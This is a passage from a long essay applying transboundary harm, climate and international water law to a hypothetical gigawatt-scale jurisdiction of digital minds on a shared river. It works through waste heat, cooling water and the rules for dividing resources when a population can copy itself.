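5. **Decision.** If they cannot agree, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take its neighbours' interests into account.

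The affected state therefore has no veto. The Commission was concerned that a state could otherwise block a lawful project by negotiating in bad faith. The affected state keeps its other legal rights, including the right to seek an impartial fact-finding commission.

The factors in the balance include the importance of the activity to the state of origin, the cost of prevention, each side's willingness to share that cost, and the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities at home. A digital jurisdiction could argue that nothing matters more to it than the computers that keep its people alive. But the states must also consider whether the activity could take place elsewhere, and software is easier to move than a smelter. Heating a small river would be harder to justify if the inhabitants could run on machines beside a cold sea instead.

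The six-month wait could be a serious burden. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience it as five centuries. The parties could agree on a shorter period, but human officials would still need time to read the assessment.

### Dredging and road building on the San Juan River

In 2015 the International Court of Justice ruled on two disputes between Nicaragua and Costa Rica over the San Juan River, part of which runs along their border. Nicaragua was dredging the lower river to help shipping. Costa Rica feared that this would take water from the Colorado River, a branch in its own territory, and damage a wetland. Nicaragua said that a road Costa Rica had built along its own bank was damaging the environment. The road was 160 kilometres long, according to LatinNews' *World Court rules against Managua* (2015).

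In *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road* (2015), the International Court of Justice explained when a state must carry out an environmental impact assessment. Before starting an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment, the state must check for a risk of significant harm and, if there is one, carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour where that is necessary to work out preventive measures. The Court had referred to industrial activities in the earlier *Pulp Mills* case, but in 2015 it held that the principle applies to proposed activities generally. A court would therefore not have to decide whether running digital minds is an industrial activity.

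The Court found that the dredging had not required an assessment. Nicaragua had studied the effects on its own environment in 2006 and concluded that the Colorado's flow would not change significantly. Experts for both countries later agreed. Nicaragua estimated that dredging affected less than 2 percent of the water flowing into the Colorado, and Costa Rica suggested no higher figure. Because there was no risk of significant harm, Nicaragua also had no duty to notify or consult Costa Rica. Costa Rica produced evidence that the Colorado's flow had fallen significantly between January 2011 and October 2014, but it could not show that the cause was dredging rather than the low rainfall in those years.

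In the road case, by contrast, Costa Rica had violated its duty to carry out an assessment but not its substantive environmental duties, according to the International Court of Justice's press release, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015). Maljean-Dubois cites this as an example of a state breaching due diligence without causing significant harm. The Commission's early plans had been more lenient. Pemmaraju recalls that Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the work from 1978, proposed that missing a procedural step should not by itself give another state a right of action. After the 2015 judgment, a digital jurisdiction that built before taking measurements could be in breach even if the river was unharmed.

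The dredging decision should not encourage builders to skip the assessment. Nicaragua succeeded because the evidence before the Court, including testimony from both sides' experts, supported its view that there had been no significant risk, and the evidence in another state's case might not.

### Applying the conditions to the river example

The 10-gigawatt digital jurisdiction would easily meet most of the conditions. International law does not prohibit computing, and the state of origin would be either the host or, if it is a state, the jurisdiction itself.

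If all the heat went into the river, it would warm the water by about 2.4 degrees Celsius at normal flow and about 12 degrees in the dry season. Warming of 12 degrees would very probably cause significant harm downstream, so the state of origin would have to carry out a full assessment before construction began. If the jurisdiction generated its own power by burning fuel, a separate treaty on transboundary impact assessment might also apply, because it covers thermal power stations.

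Cooling towers would raise a closer question. If they removed all the heat by evaporating river water, they would use about 4 cubic metres a second, which is 0.4 percent of the normal flow and 2 percent of the dry-season flow. The dry-season share is close to the one in the San Juan case, but the Court judged the evidence about one river and did not set a general 2 percent threshold. Losing that share might still harm farmers who irrigate from this river in the dry season.

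The physical consequences test divides the spillovers as follows:

| Spillover | Passes the test? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warm water in the river | Yes | The current carries heat across the border |
| Water lost to cooling | Yes | Less water reaches the downstream country |
| A spill of cooling chemicals | Yes | The river carries the chemicals downstream |
| Strain on a shared power grid | In part | An overloaded line can cause a blackout, but a higher electricity price is a market effect |
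| Falling wages | No | Employers and customers choose cheaper digital labour |
| Cultural change | No | The effect depends on how people respond to ideas |

The power grid is the hardest case. If the computers' demand overloads a line and causes a blackout across the border, the link is physical. If the grid's operator instead cuts off the downstream towns and keeps the computers running, a human decision comes between the demand and the harm. The June 2001 wording might have excluded this second case, while the final commentary leaves more room to argue about it.

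### Whether the rule is too vague to follow

The rule contains no numbers that an engineer could use to design the cooling system. "Significant", "appropriate" and "equitable" all depend on the circumstances. Pemmaraju quotes a 1983 report in which Quentin-Baxter acknowledged a more basic objection, that state practice was too varied for any rule to emerge. Quentin-Baxter replied that one element was constant: a state in whose territory a danger arises has a duty to other states to contain it, if possible on terms agreed with them. Maljean-Dubois adds that international courts are used to applying "fuzzy or variable notions" such as reasonableness and equity.

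These replies show that the duty exists and that a court can apply it after a dispute has arisen, but the engineer cannot use them to work out how warm the water may be. The procedural duties offer more guidance, because anyone can check whether an assessment exists and whether the neighbour has received it. The Commission also had a good reason to avoid being too specific. It chose not to list the activities covered because new technology would quickly make the list out of date, and a list drawn up in 2001 would probably have left out cities of digital minds.

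The duty's vagueness could cause more trouble between humans and digital minds than between two human states. Courts can judge what is reasonable partly by what governments normally do, and at first digital governments would have no track record. Each side might sincerely think the other was asking too much. A treaty for the river could set fixed limits like those at Trail, such as a maximum water temperature at the border for each month, and so avoid many of these arguments. The general duty would then cover harms the negotiators had not foreseen.

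## Waste heat

Heat in a river is the spillover most like the fumes in the Trail Smelter case, because a thermometer and a flow gauge are enough to work out a single source's effect. The resemblance is weaker for heat in the air around a data center, and weakest for the planet as a whole, where every country's heat adds up and no single country causes the harm.

### Heating a river

A river's temperature rise equals the heat that enters it each second, divided by the heat needed to warm the passing water by one degree:

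ΔT = P / (ρ × c × Q)

Here P is the power in watts, ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), c is its heat capacity (about 4,186 joules to warm a kilogram by 1°C), and Q is the flow in cubic metres per second. In the river example, warming the normal flow by one degree takes about 4.2 gigawatts, so 10 gigawatts warm it by 2.4 degrees. In the dry season one degree takes only 0.84 gigawatts, so the same 10 gigawatts warm the river by about 12 degrees. The formula assumes that the heat mixes evenly, but water near the outlet would be hotter. The river would gradually lose the extra heat to the air, but nearly all of it would still be in the water at a border just downstream.

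Germany and Switzerland faced a similar problem when they planned nuclear power stations on the Rhine and its tributary the Aare. *From cooling water war to cooling towers* (2025), an article in *Water Alternatives*, describes their efforts between 1965 and 1972 to limit the warming of the rivers. As the title indicates, they turned to cooling towers, which send the heat into the air instead.

According to the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine, authorities normally allow no additional heat discharges once the Rhine or a tributary passes 28°C. Some power stations had to restrict their operation during the hot, dry August of 2018.

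Applied to the river example, a limit of 28°C would allow the digital jurisdiction to release the following amounts of heat:

| River temperature on arrival | Normal flow | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 33 gigawatts | 6.7 gigawatts |
| 24°C | 17 gigawatts | 3.3 gigawatts |
| 27°C | 4.2 gigawatts | 0.8 gigawatts |

The river could absorb the waste heat of three such jurisdictions on a cool day at normal flow, but less than a tenth of the heat from one in a hot dry season. A rule based on flow alone, like the one that would cut the allowance to 2 gigawatts in the dry season, would still let the jurisdiction heat a 27°C river well past the temperature limit.

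Older users may already have claimed much of a river's capacity to absorb heat. For the Rhine in 2001 to 2010, ICPR estimated that half of the approved heat discharges would warm the river by about 1°C in August, especially below the German city of Worms. If warming rises in proportion to discharge, full use of the permits would add about 2°C. Plant closures can free some of this capacity. The closure of four reactor units in 2011 seems to have halved the discharges between Karlsruhe and Worms, according to ICPR's *Development of Rhine*.

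But climate change is reducing that room. The ICPR found that the Rhine at Basel warmed by 0.4°C per decade between 1978 and 2023, or about 1.8°C in all, even though power stations and other users were discharging less heat. Causing the same warming in the river example at normal flow would take 7.5 gigawatts of waste heat. A digital jurisdiction that met its limit when it opened could therefore breach it a few decades later without adding any processors.

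A government may also relax a limit just when it starts to matter. Daily News Hungary's *Paks nuclear power plant free to overheat the Danube in the future?* reports on a decree that could loosen the 30°C limit for Hungary's Paks nuclear plant. Supporters could argue that keeping the limit would threaten the electricity supply, raise prices, and wear out the reactors through repeated changes in output. A digital government would face even more pressure to relax a limit if the alternative were pausing some of its inhabitants. A treaty limit would be safer for the downstream country than a domestic one, because the digital government could not lawfully change it alone.

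### Heating the air nearby

Cooling towers and fans would warm the air instead of the river, but the effects of a single source are much harder to trace in air. The best direct measurements come from Phoenix, Arizona. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how David Sailor and two colleagues mounted fast temperature sensors on several cars and drove around four data centers between June and October 2025, measuring the air upwind and downwind at the same time. The sites ranged from 36 to 169 megawatts and relied mainly on air cooling.

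Question of Cities' *Data Center Waste Heat as an Emerging Urban Thermal Hazard* reports that air downwind of the data centers was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average and up to 2.2°C warmer at the peak. The researchers could detect the warming up to a third of a mile (about 500 metres) away. Four sites in one desert city are a small sample, but comparing upwind and downwind air at the same time rules out many other explanations, such as a hot afternoon.

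Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) made a much larger claim in *The data heat island effect*. They used satellite images from 2004 to 2024 to compare land temperatures around data centers before and after the centers opened, leaving out sites in dense urban areas. The land was 2.07°C warmer on average after opening, with increases of 0.3 to 9.1°C at individual sites, and the effect reached as far as 10 kilometres. They estimated that more than 340 million people could be affected.

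Waste heat almost certainly cannot explain those figures. The blogger Andy Masley imagined a 100-megawatt data center that put all its heat into the ground within 1.6 kilometres. Each square metre would receive about 12.5 watts, less than the 15 watts or more needed to keep it 1.5°C warmer. In practice most of the heat would rise and blow away, and Masley estimated that the ground would warm by only 0.02 to 0.05°C. Uptime Institute (2026), an industry body, adds that operators switch on data centers gradually, so their heat could not have caused the sudden jump in the satellite data.

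In November, a study in Environmental Research Letters reached a similar conclusion. Harper (2026) reports in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* that it compared 13 years of satellite images of 12 data centers near Tokyo with control sites. It found minimal warming at night, when server heat should be easiest to detect. The regional warming reported in the earlier study would have required 6 to 43 times more heat than the buildings can release.

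The cause of the original 2°C is still unclear. Masley thinks the satellites were mostly detecting roofs and car parks, which get hotter than grass, but admits that this does not explain the sudden jump. The Tokyo study reached the same conclusion as Masley about waste heat, but found that the ground became 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler by day after a data center opened, because the building's roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced.

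These findings are consistent with the Phoenix results, which concern air close to the buildings. People may also notice the combined heat of a cluster of data centers. CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* reported in August 2026 that researchers thought residents of Slough were probably feeling heat from the town's many data centers. Waste heat from existing data centers could therefore matter across a border a few hundred metres away, but there is no good evidence that it causes harm 10 kilometres away.

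The digital jurisdiction in the river example would use almost 60 times as much power as the largest Phoenix site. Applying the river formula to air instead of water gives a rough idea of the effect. If a wind of 3 metres a second crossed a site 5 kilometres wide and mixed the heat through a layer of air 1 kilometre deep, all 10 gigawatts would warm that air by about half a degree. With a wind of 2 metres a second and a layer only 200 metres deep, as might happen on a still night, the air would warm by about 4 degrees. Heat this concentrated would tend to rise and mix into a deeper layer, so the second figure is probably too high. A downstream town might prefer half a degree of warmer air to 12 degrees of warmer water, but it would find the half degree harder to distinguish from ordinary weather.

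### Heating the planet

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps just under 4 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by roughly 3°C over time. Energy use would have to grow about a hundredfold for its heat to have the same effect.

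At 3 percent growth a year, energy use would take about 156 years to rise from today's human total to 2,000 terawatts. A digital economy that started from the same total and doubled its energy use every year would get there in less than seven. It would take 200,000 jurisdictions like the 10-gigawatt one to use that much power.

For now, carbon dioxide warms the planet much more than waste heat does. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps about 2 watts per square metre, more than fifty times the direct heat from all human energy use. A digital jurisdiction that burned gas would therefore harm the climate mostly through its exhaust.

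The source of the energy also determines how much of the heat is new. Coal, gas, uranium and fusion fuel hold energy that would have stayed there if nobody had used it. Sunlight arrives whether or not anyone uses it. If a solar panel covers dark ground that would have absorbed the light, the computers it powers release heat that the ground would have released anyway, and the planet gains almost no extra heat.

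Solar panels on bright ground can add more heat than the computers use. Suppose a desert reflects 35 percent of the sunlight, while a panel reflects 10 percent and turns 20 percent into electricity. For every 20 units of electricity, the panel absorbs 25 more units of sunlight than the desert would. Panels on dark roofs would avoid most of this extra heat. Solar power would not help the river, however, because it would collect energy over a wide area and release it all at the cooling outlet.

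Moving the computers into orbit would remove nearly all of their heat from the Earth. They could run on sunlight that would otherwise miss the planet, and radiate their waste heat into space. Without air or water to carry the heat away, they would need about 11 square kilometres of radiators to shed 10 gigawatts, assuming ideal panels that radiate from both sides at 27°C. The benefit would disappear if satellites instead beamed the energy down to computers on the ground, because that energy would add heat to the Earth. Although orbiting computers would give neighbours on Earth less reason to complain about temperature, rocket exhaust and falling debris would become greater concerns.

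### The 2025 climate opinion

Planet-wide damage from waste heat would have no single source like the smelter at Trail. If thousands of cities together released enough heat to damage crops, each could truthfully say that its own heat made almost no difference. The International Court of Justice faced this problem with greenhouse gases in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested.

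The opinion would apply directly to emissions from a gas-fired digital city. It does not cover waste heat as such, so applying it to a nuclear-powered city would require an analogy. The analogy is good because the Court relied on the general duty to prevent significant environmental harm as well as on climate treaties.

In the text published by the United Nations, the Court rejected some governments' argument that this duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, since it had already recognised in 1996 that the duty protects areas beyond any state's control. It held that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of many states and private actors, even if each state's share is hard to identify. An activity too small to matter alone can still contribute to that risk, and states must assess how its effects would add to those of other activities.

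The Court called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent". States must pass and enforce laws that can achieve deep and lasting cuts in emissions. They must assess particularly significant new projects individually, though they can use general procedures for smaller ones. They must also take precautions against plausible risks without waiting for full scientific certainty. A state is responsible for its own failure to regulate a private company, so a host state could not avoid responsibility by saying that the company, or the digital minds, ran the processors.

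The Court chose a stringent standard partly because climate science has established the danger beyond dispute. No such danger has been established for waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre. Precaution might still require governments to plan ahead if digital energy use began doubling every year, because the main uncertainty would be future growth, with little doubt about the physics.

The Court held that the climate treaties do not replace the general duty, so a digital state would still have that duty even if it joined none of them. It would also have to cooperate in good faith. States do not have to conclude a treaty, but they must work together on concrete targets or on a method for deciding each state's contribution.

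#### Responsibility and causation

The wrongful act is a state's breach of a duty, such as the duty to regulate greenhouse gas emissions with due diligence, rather than the emissions themselves. The state is responsible even if the breach does no damage, as in the San Juan road case, and a court can order it to stop. Any state may demand this, even one that has suffered no harm, because the duty is owed to all states. A digital jurisdiction recognised as a state could therefore complain about human emissions too.

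Compensation and other reparation require proof of causation. Some governments told the Court that climate change was too diffuse for anyone to prove it, and others wanted the Court to presume it. The Court accepted neither position. It required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage, which involves two questions:

1. Did climate change caused by humans produce the event or trend, such as a heatwave?
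2. How much of the resulting damage can be attributed to a particular state or group of states?

Science can often answer the first question. The second depends on the evidence in each case. The Court admitted that the link is more tenuous than with local pollution, but pointed out that scientists can calculate each state's total emissions, past and present. An injured state can bring a claim against one wrongdoer without suing the others. In an earlier case about the war in Congo, the Court had accepted that judges may need to divide responsibility for an injury among several actors.

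If the damage is certain but its amount is not, a court may, in exceptional cases, award an overall sum within the range that the evidence supports. Restitution could include rebuilding infrastructure or restoring ecosystems. The Court did not decide whether states must pay for harm from lawful acts, because it read the General Assembly's question as covering only breaches.

These rules make it possible to sue one of many emitters, but not every such case would be worth bringing. The 10-gigawatt jurisdiction would produce one two-thousandth of the direct heat from human energy use, and its heat would account for a far smaller share of total warming, including that caused by carbon dioxide. A distant country would struggle to link any measurable loss to this heat, but the downstream country could measure the warm water at the border.

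The opinion is more useful for a river heated by several sources. If five power stations and a digital city each warmed the water by half a degree, none could defend itself simply by arguing that half a degree was harmless. Each state of origin would have to consider the combined three degrees. The opinion gives no formula for deciding which of the six should cut its discharge first.

### What followed in 2026

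Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that had led the campaign for the opinion, then tried to turn it into a political commitment. Its draft resolution demanded full compensation, according to the headline of the Pacific Islands News Association's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a resolution backing the opinion. allAfrica (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen.

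The vote followed a US campaign to block the resolution (Firmin, 2026, *UN Climate Resolution*). It shows broad support for the Court's reasoning but did not make the opinion binding. American opposition matters for digital jurisdictions because the United States has more data centers than any other country and would be an obvious host for them.

Domestic courts may have more immediate influence. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that some have already cited the opinion, including in a ruling that the Dutch government had done too little to protect people on the Caribbean island of Bonaire. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the resolution will help future climate cases. Vanuatu wants the opinion to guide the next round of climate negotiations, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026).

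### Dividing a heat budget

If governments agreed to limit new heat to 0.4 watts per square metre, a tenth of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, they could allow about 200 terawatts of heat from nuclear, fossil and other stored energy. Humans already use about a tenth of this, counting energy from all sources for simplicity. Governments would then have to decide who could use the remaining 180 terawatts.

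If they let everyone keep existing uses and gave the rest to whoever built first, digital minds might take nearly all of it, because they could probably build faster. Human countries that were still poor would have little room to grow. Equal shares per person would be even worse for humans if digital minds could copy themselves, for the same reason that copying threatens one-person-one-vote democracy. Among 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds, the human share would be about 2 terawatts, a tenth of what humans use now.

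The Court's opinion suggests using the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities instead, under which states divide the burden fairly according to their past and current emissions, abilities and circumstances. A new digital jurisdiction would have almost no past emissions, which would reduce its share, but it might have exceptional technical ability, which would increase it. The Court added that a state's duties grow with its capacity, so a jurisdiction whose economy doubled every year could not expect to keep any allowance made for newcomers for long.

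Past emissions also matter less for waste heat than for carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so emissions from a coal plant that closed in 1950 still take up part of a carbon budget. Waste heat eventually escapes to space, so humans would owe little for what they released in the past. But if the agreed limit were a maximum global temperature, digital minds could fairly object that human carbon dioxide had already caused much of the allowed warming.

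The strongest human argument would be that people have fewer alternatives. They cannot live in orbit cheaply or slow themselves down during a heatwave, whereas digital minds might be able to do both. It would be reasonable to reserve enough heat for human needs and expect digital minds to move much of their growth to captured sunlight or orbit, provided that humans also cut their carbon emissions. The Court's opinion requires states to negotiate a method in good faith, though it does not require this division. A digital state that kept building while refusing to discuss its share could therefore be in breach before the planet had measurably warmed.

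## Water, energy and other shared resources

In the example, cooling towers would prevent most of the river's warming, but they evaporate river water, so the downstream country would receive less of it. Both sides are entitled to use the river, and their dispute would be over how much each may take.

### Taking and buying

A digital jurisdiction takes from a shared resource when its use leaves physically less for its neighbour. For example, water that evaporates from its cooling towers cannot reach a farm downstream, whatever anyone pays for it. The jurisdiction buys a resource when a seller in human territory agrees to supply it at a price. Buying can also harm third parties, but it does so through the market, for instance by raising electricity prices.

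A digital jurisdiction that imports electricity under contract from a human grid is buying energy, but one that pumps gas from a field under the border is taking it from its neighbour, because the gas flows underground towards the wells. Buying electricity can also deprive a downstream country of water it never sold, if a power company upstream evaporates more river water to generate that electricity.

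### Rival rules for a shared river

In 1895 Mexico complained that American farmers were taking so much water from the Rio Grande that Mexican communities ran short. The US Attorney General, Judson Harmon, advised that international law did not oblige the United States to leave them any water, because a state's sovereignty over its own territory was absolute. Under this "Harmon doctrine", a digital jurisdiction could drain a shared river. The United States nevertheless compromised in a 1906 treaty, promising Mexico 60,000 acre-feet a year (about 74 million cubic metres) while denying that Mexico had any legal right to the water.

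By contrast, the no-harm rule, applied strictly to quantities of water, would favour whoever used the river first, because almost any large new use upstream reduces an established use downstream. A poor upstream country that built its dams late could never catch up.

Equitable use is the compromise. Each state is entitled to a reasonable share, which need not be an equal one. The main treaty is the UN Watercourses Convention, whose text appears in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997). Article 5 states the principle, and Article 6 lists factors to weigh:

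- geography, climate and other natural conditions
- each state's social and economic needs
- the population that depends on the water
- the effects of one state's uses on the others
- existing and potential uses
- conservation and its costs
- the availability of comparable alternatives

No factor has a fixed weight. Under Article 10, no kind of use has automatic priority, but states must resolve conflicts with "special regard" to "vital human needs".

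Article 7 repeats the duty to prevent significant harm. Negotiators argued for years about how this duty fits with Article 5, and the UN Watercourses Convention website lists the question among the issues that delayed the treaty. The final text says that if significant harm happens anyway, the state causing it must try to remove or reduce it, with due regard for equitable use, and discuss compensation where appropriate. That wording suggests that a reasonable use may continue even if it does some significant harm. A downstream state can answer that Article 7 is a separate duty, and that Article 10 refers conflicts to Articles 5, 6 and 7 without ranking them. The first reading is more workable for quantities of water, because when a river is too small for everyone, any division leaves someone short, and a strict ban on harm could not settle who gets what.

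The Convention needed 35 ratifications and came into force only in 2014, according to AWARD's *UN Convention on Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses (1997)*, so customary law still governs many rivers. One is the Silala, which flows from Bolivia into Chile. A railway company built channels on the Bolivian side in 1928, and Bolivia at first denied that the rules on shared rivers applied to the extra flow they created, but it changed its position during the case. Both countries accepted that customary law entitled each to a reasonable share of all the water, whether its flow was natural or artificial, so the International Court of Justice had nothing to decide on that point in *Dispute over the Status and Use of the Waters of the Silala* (2022).

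The Silala judgment is therefore weaker authority on equitable use than a contested ruling would have been, but it is still informative. Chile accepted that Bolivia could dismantle the channels and that a smaller flow would not in itself violate Chile's rights, so a reasonable share is not a permanent right to the same amount of water. The Court also declined to address hypothetical future uses, so a downstream country probably could not ask it today to rule on the water needs of a digital population that might exist in ten years.

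### No veto for the neighbour

A right to a reasonable share does not include a right to approve projects upstream. The leading authority is the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957). The lake lies in the French Pyrenees and drains through the River Carol into Spain, where farmers use the water for irrigation. France wanted to dam the lake, raising its capacity from 17 million to 70 million cubic metres, and divert its water towards another river to generate electricity. A tunnel would return an equal amount of water to the Carol before it crossed the border.

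Spain argued that France first needed Spain's agreement. The tribunal replied that this requirement would let one state paralyse another's authority over its own territory, and that only "clear and convincing evidence" could establish such a rule. It found no such evidence in custom or in the two countries' 1866 treaty.

France did have to consult in good faith and consider every Spanish interest that the works might affect, including interests that were not legal rights. Over the years, it had gone from offering compensation without returning any water to offering a partial return, then a full one. By 1956 it was offering to time the releases to suit Spanish farmers and to keep a reserve for exceptionally dry years. The tribunal ruled in France's favour, and the two governments later agreed to the return of water equal to the natural flow diverted, according to the International Water Law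 Project's *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*.

Cooling towers could not meet that standard, because they do not return the water. The award also does not protect an upstream state that returns water in a worse condition. The tribunal observed that Spain could have argued that the returned water would have a harmful temperature or chemical composition, but had not.

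Spain also feared that the works would make France physically able to cut off the river. The tribunal answered that the law does not presume bad faith, and that no rule forbids a state from acquiring means it could misuse against a neighbour. It added that if France did so, it would dry out its own farms and invite reprisals. This last point would be less reassuring to people downstream of a digital jurisdiction, which might have no farms on the river and little fear of reprisals. They would have good reason to ask for joint control of any dam or intake.

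The Convention gives the downstream state something close to a temporary veto. That state normally has six months to study a project, or a year if the study is especially difficult, and the upstream state may not proceed without the downstream state's consent during that time.

### A fixed minimum flow

Terms such as "reasonable" do not specify an amount of water, but a tribunal can set one. India and Pakistan share the Indus and its tributaries under a 1960 treaty. India planned a hydroelectric plant that would divert water from one tributary, the Kishenganga (called the Neelum in Pakistan), and Pakistan planned its own plant downstream. In February 2013 a court of arbitration allowed the diversion but required India to leave a minimum flow in the river.

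The final award, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Indus Waters Kishenganga Arbitration* (2013), set the minimum flow that India must release into the river at 9 cubic metres a second. India had proposed 4.25 and Pakistan 80, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Indus Waters Kishenganga Arbitration*. The judges thought that about 12 would be appropriate on environmental grounds alone, but the treaty also gave India a right to run its plant effectively. They decided that India should have at least half of the average flow in the driest months. A minimum of 9 would reduce the plant's annual output by about 5.7 percent compared with India's proposed 4.25. Whenever the river carries less than 9, India must release all of it.

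India's plant had priority because India had coupled "intent with action" between 2004 and 2006, earlier than Pakistan. A similar rule would favour digital minds, who could probably build faster. Pakistan said that its farmers would need more water in future but submitted no estimate, so the judges left farming out of the calculation.

Applying the Kishenganga numbers to the river example would be a mistake. Under them, the digital jurisdiction could take half of the dry-season flow and evaporate 100 cubic metres a second, enough to remove about 245 gigawatts of heat. The downstream country would have no grounds for complaint until the jurisdiction was almost 25 times its present size.

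Even a precise award does not guarantee cooperation. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty in April 2025 after an attack in Kashmir. That August, a tribunal ruled that India must generally "let flow" the western rivers for Pakistan's use (Dawn, *Govt hails Hague court's award saying India must 'let flow' waters*, 2025).

### How much water cooling would take

Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.45 million joules of heat. The water needed each second is the power divided by the density of water and by this figure:

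Q = P / (ρ × L) = 10,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 2,450,000) ≈ 4.1 cubic metres a second

Even in the dry season, that consumption is only 2 percent of the river's flow. The alternative is to pass river water through the cooling system and return it 10°C warmer. This would require about 240 cubic metres a second, more than the entire dry-season flow, though almost all of the water would go back to the river.

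The jurisdiction could combine the methods, but temperature limits would restrict it most when water was scarcest. With a limit of 28°C and a dry-season river arriving at 27°C, it could release only 0.8 gigawatts of heat into the river. Evaporation would have to remove the other 9.2 gigawatts, which would use 3.8 cubic metres of water a second. Air cooling with fans would use almost no water but more electricity.

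Generating the electricity could take more water than cooling the computers. A nuclear power station turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so supplying 10 gigawatts produces about 20 gigawatts of waste heat. If the stations stood on the same river and used cooling towers, they would evaporate another 8 cubic metres a second, bringing the total to 12, or 6 percent of the dry-season flow. An assessment that covered only the computers would leave out two thirds of the loss. Wind or solar power would avoid nearly all of the extra 8 cubic metres a second.

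The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 percent of the global total, and projected about 945 by 2030. Later in 2025, the research firm Gartner estimated that year's use at 448 terawatt-hours. The jurisdiction's 88 terawatt-hours would be about a fifth of Gartner's estimate. The agency also estimated that data centers consumed about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to produce their electricity. The jurisdiction's own towers would evaporate about 130 billion litres a year.

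### When a population can copy itself

The population that depends on the river is a factor under Article 6. The drafters were surely thinking of people, whose numbers seldom grow by more than a few percent a year. Digital minds could double their numbers as fast as they could get hardware, and by becoming more efficient they could multiply without new hardware.

Suppose that 5 million people depend on the river downstream, and that a tribunal divided the dry-season flow strictly by headcount. The result would depend on how much power each digital mind needed:

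| Power per mind | Digital minds | Human share of the flow | Water per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 watts | 10 million | 33 percent | 1,150 litres |
| 100 watts | 100 million | 4.8 percent | 165 litres |
| 10 watts | 1 billion | 0.5 percent | 17 litres |

In every row the computers draw 10 gigawatts and the towers evaporate 4 cubic metres a second, so the digital jurisdiction's claim to water grows while its need stays the same. In the last row people would not have enough water for washing and cooking, while the digital jurisdiction would hold rights to nearly 50 times the water it used.

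Article 6 does not require such a result. Population is one factor among several, and a tribunal could reasonably give more weight to the water a population needs. It could also decide that "population" means human beings, but this would be harder to defend if the digital jurisdiction were a recognised state.

A second difficulty would remain even if the number of digital minds never changed. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might qualify because it needs few resources to run, because it runs fast enough to have many years of experience in one calendar year, or because its designers made its pleasures stronger and more lasting than human ones. They argue that if the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten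 digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when resources are scarce.

A commentary on the paper, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that it conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans: being more efficient individually and being more numerous. In the river case, copying would affect the population factor, which a limit on copying could address. Such a limit would not address greater efficiency, which would affect the argument about needs and also Article 5, under which states are to aim for "optimal and sustainable utilization" and its benefits.

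The law gives some protection against the efficiency argument. Article 6 refers to the social and economic needs of states, not to how much their inhabitants enjoy the water, so a country cannot now claim a larger share of a river by showing that its people are happier per litre. But human states have never faced a hundredfold difference, and a gap that large would be hard to ignore under a moral theory that counts total well-being.

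### Dividing the water

The simplest proposal is to give every mind equal weight. Shulman and Bostrom cite a principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. On this view, a copied mind that needs cooling should not count for less because of how it came to exist. But a digital jurisdiction could then increase its own entitlement whenever it liked by making more copies.

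Shulman and Bostrom suggest that societies would regulate reproduction if humans could copy themselves, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond or by making copies share their creator's vote. A river treaty could likewise let a group of copies share one claim to water. But human governments would then have to monitor who counts as a copy in a jurisdiction that is meant to govern itself. Basing shares on the population at signing would be less intrusive, but it would give no weight to minds created later.

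Alternatively, a treaty could give each jurisdiction a fixed share. A government that allowed unlimited copying would then divide its own water among more minds, and nobody would need to decide how many persons a set of duplicates contains. France and Spain did something similar in 1866. They agreed to meet the actual needs of recognised users first, then divide any remaining low-season water according to the area of nearby land that could still be irrigated, which is a useful measure because copying minds does not increase it.

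A fixed share can become unfair as circumstances change, and later generations are bound by an agreement they did not make. The Kishenganga award dealt with this by letting either country seek a new figure seven years after the diversion began. Fast-running minds would want more frequent reviews, but each review would let both sides reopen the argument about numbers.

A protected human minimum would start from Article 10. The UN working group that completed the Convention recorded its understanding that vital human needs include drinking water and the water required to grow food to prevent starvation. Household water for 5 million people, at 150 litres a day each, would take 8.7 cubic metres a second, about 4 percent of the dry-season flow. If growing a person's daily food took 3,000 litres, all from the river, the total would rise to about 182 cubic metres a second. That would leave 18 cubic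 metres a second, some of which the fish would need.

If the treaty guarantees humans only a small percentage of the river's flow, they might not get enough water. Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. They think humans could still get over 90 percent of what they want, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. But 0.01 percent of the dry-season flow is 20 litres a second, enough for the household use of about 11,500 people. Unless humans could use their new wealth to bring in water from elsewhere, the treaty would have to guarantee an amount per person.

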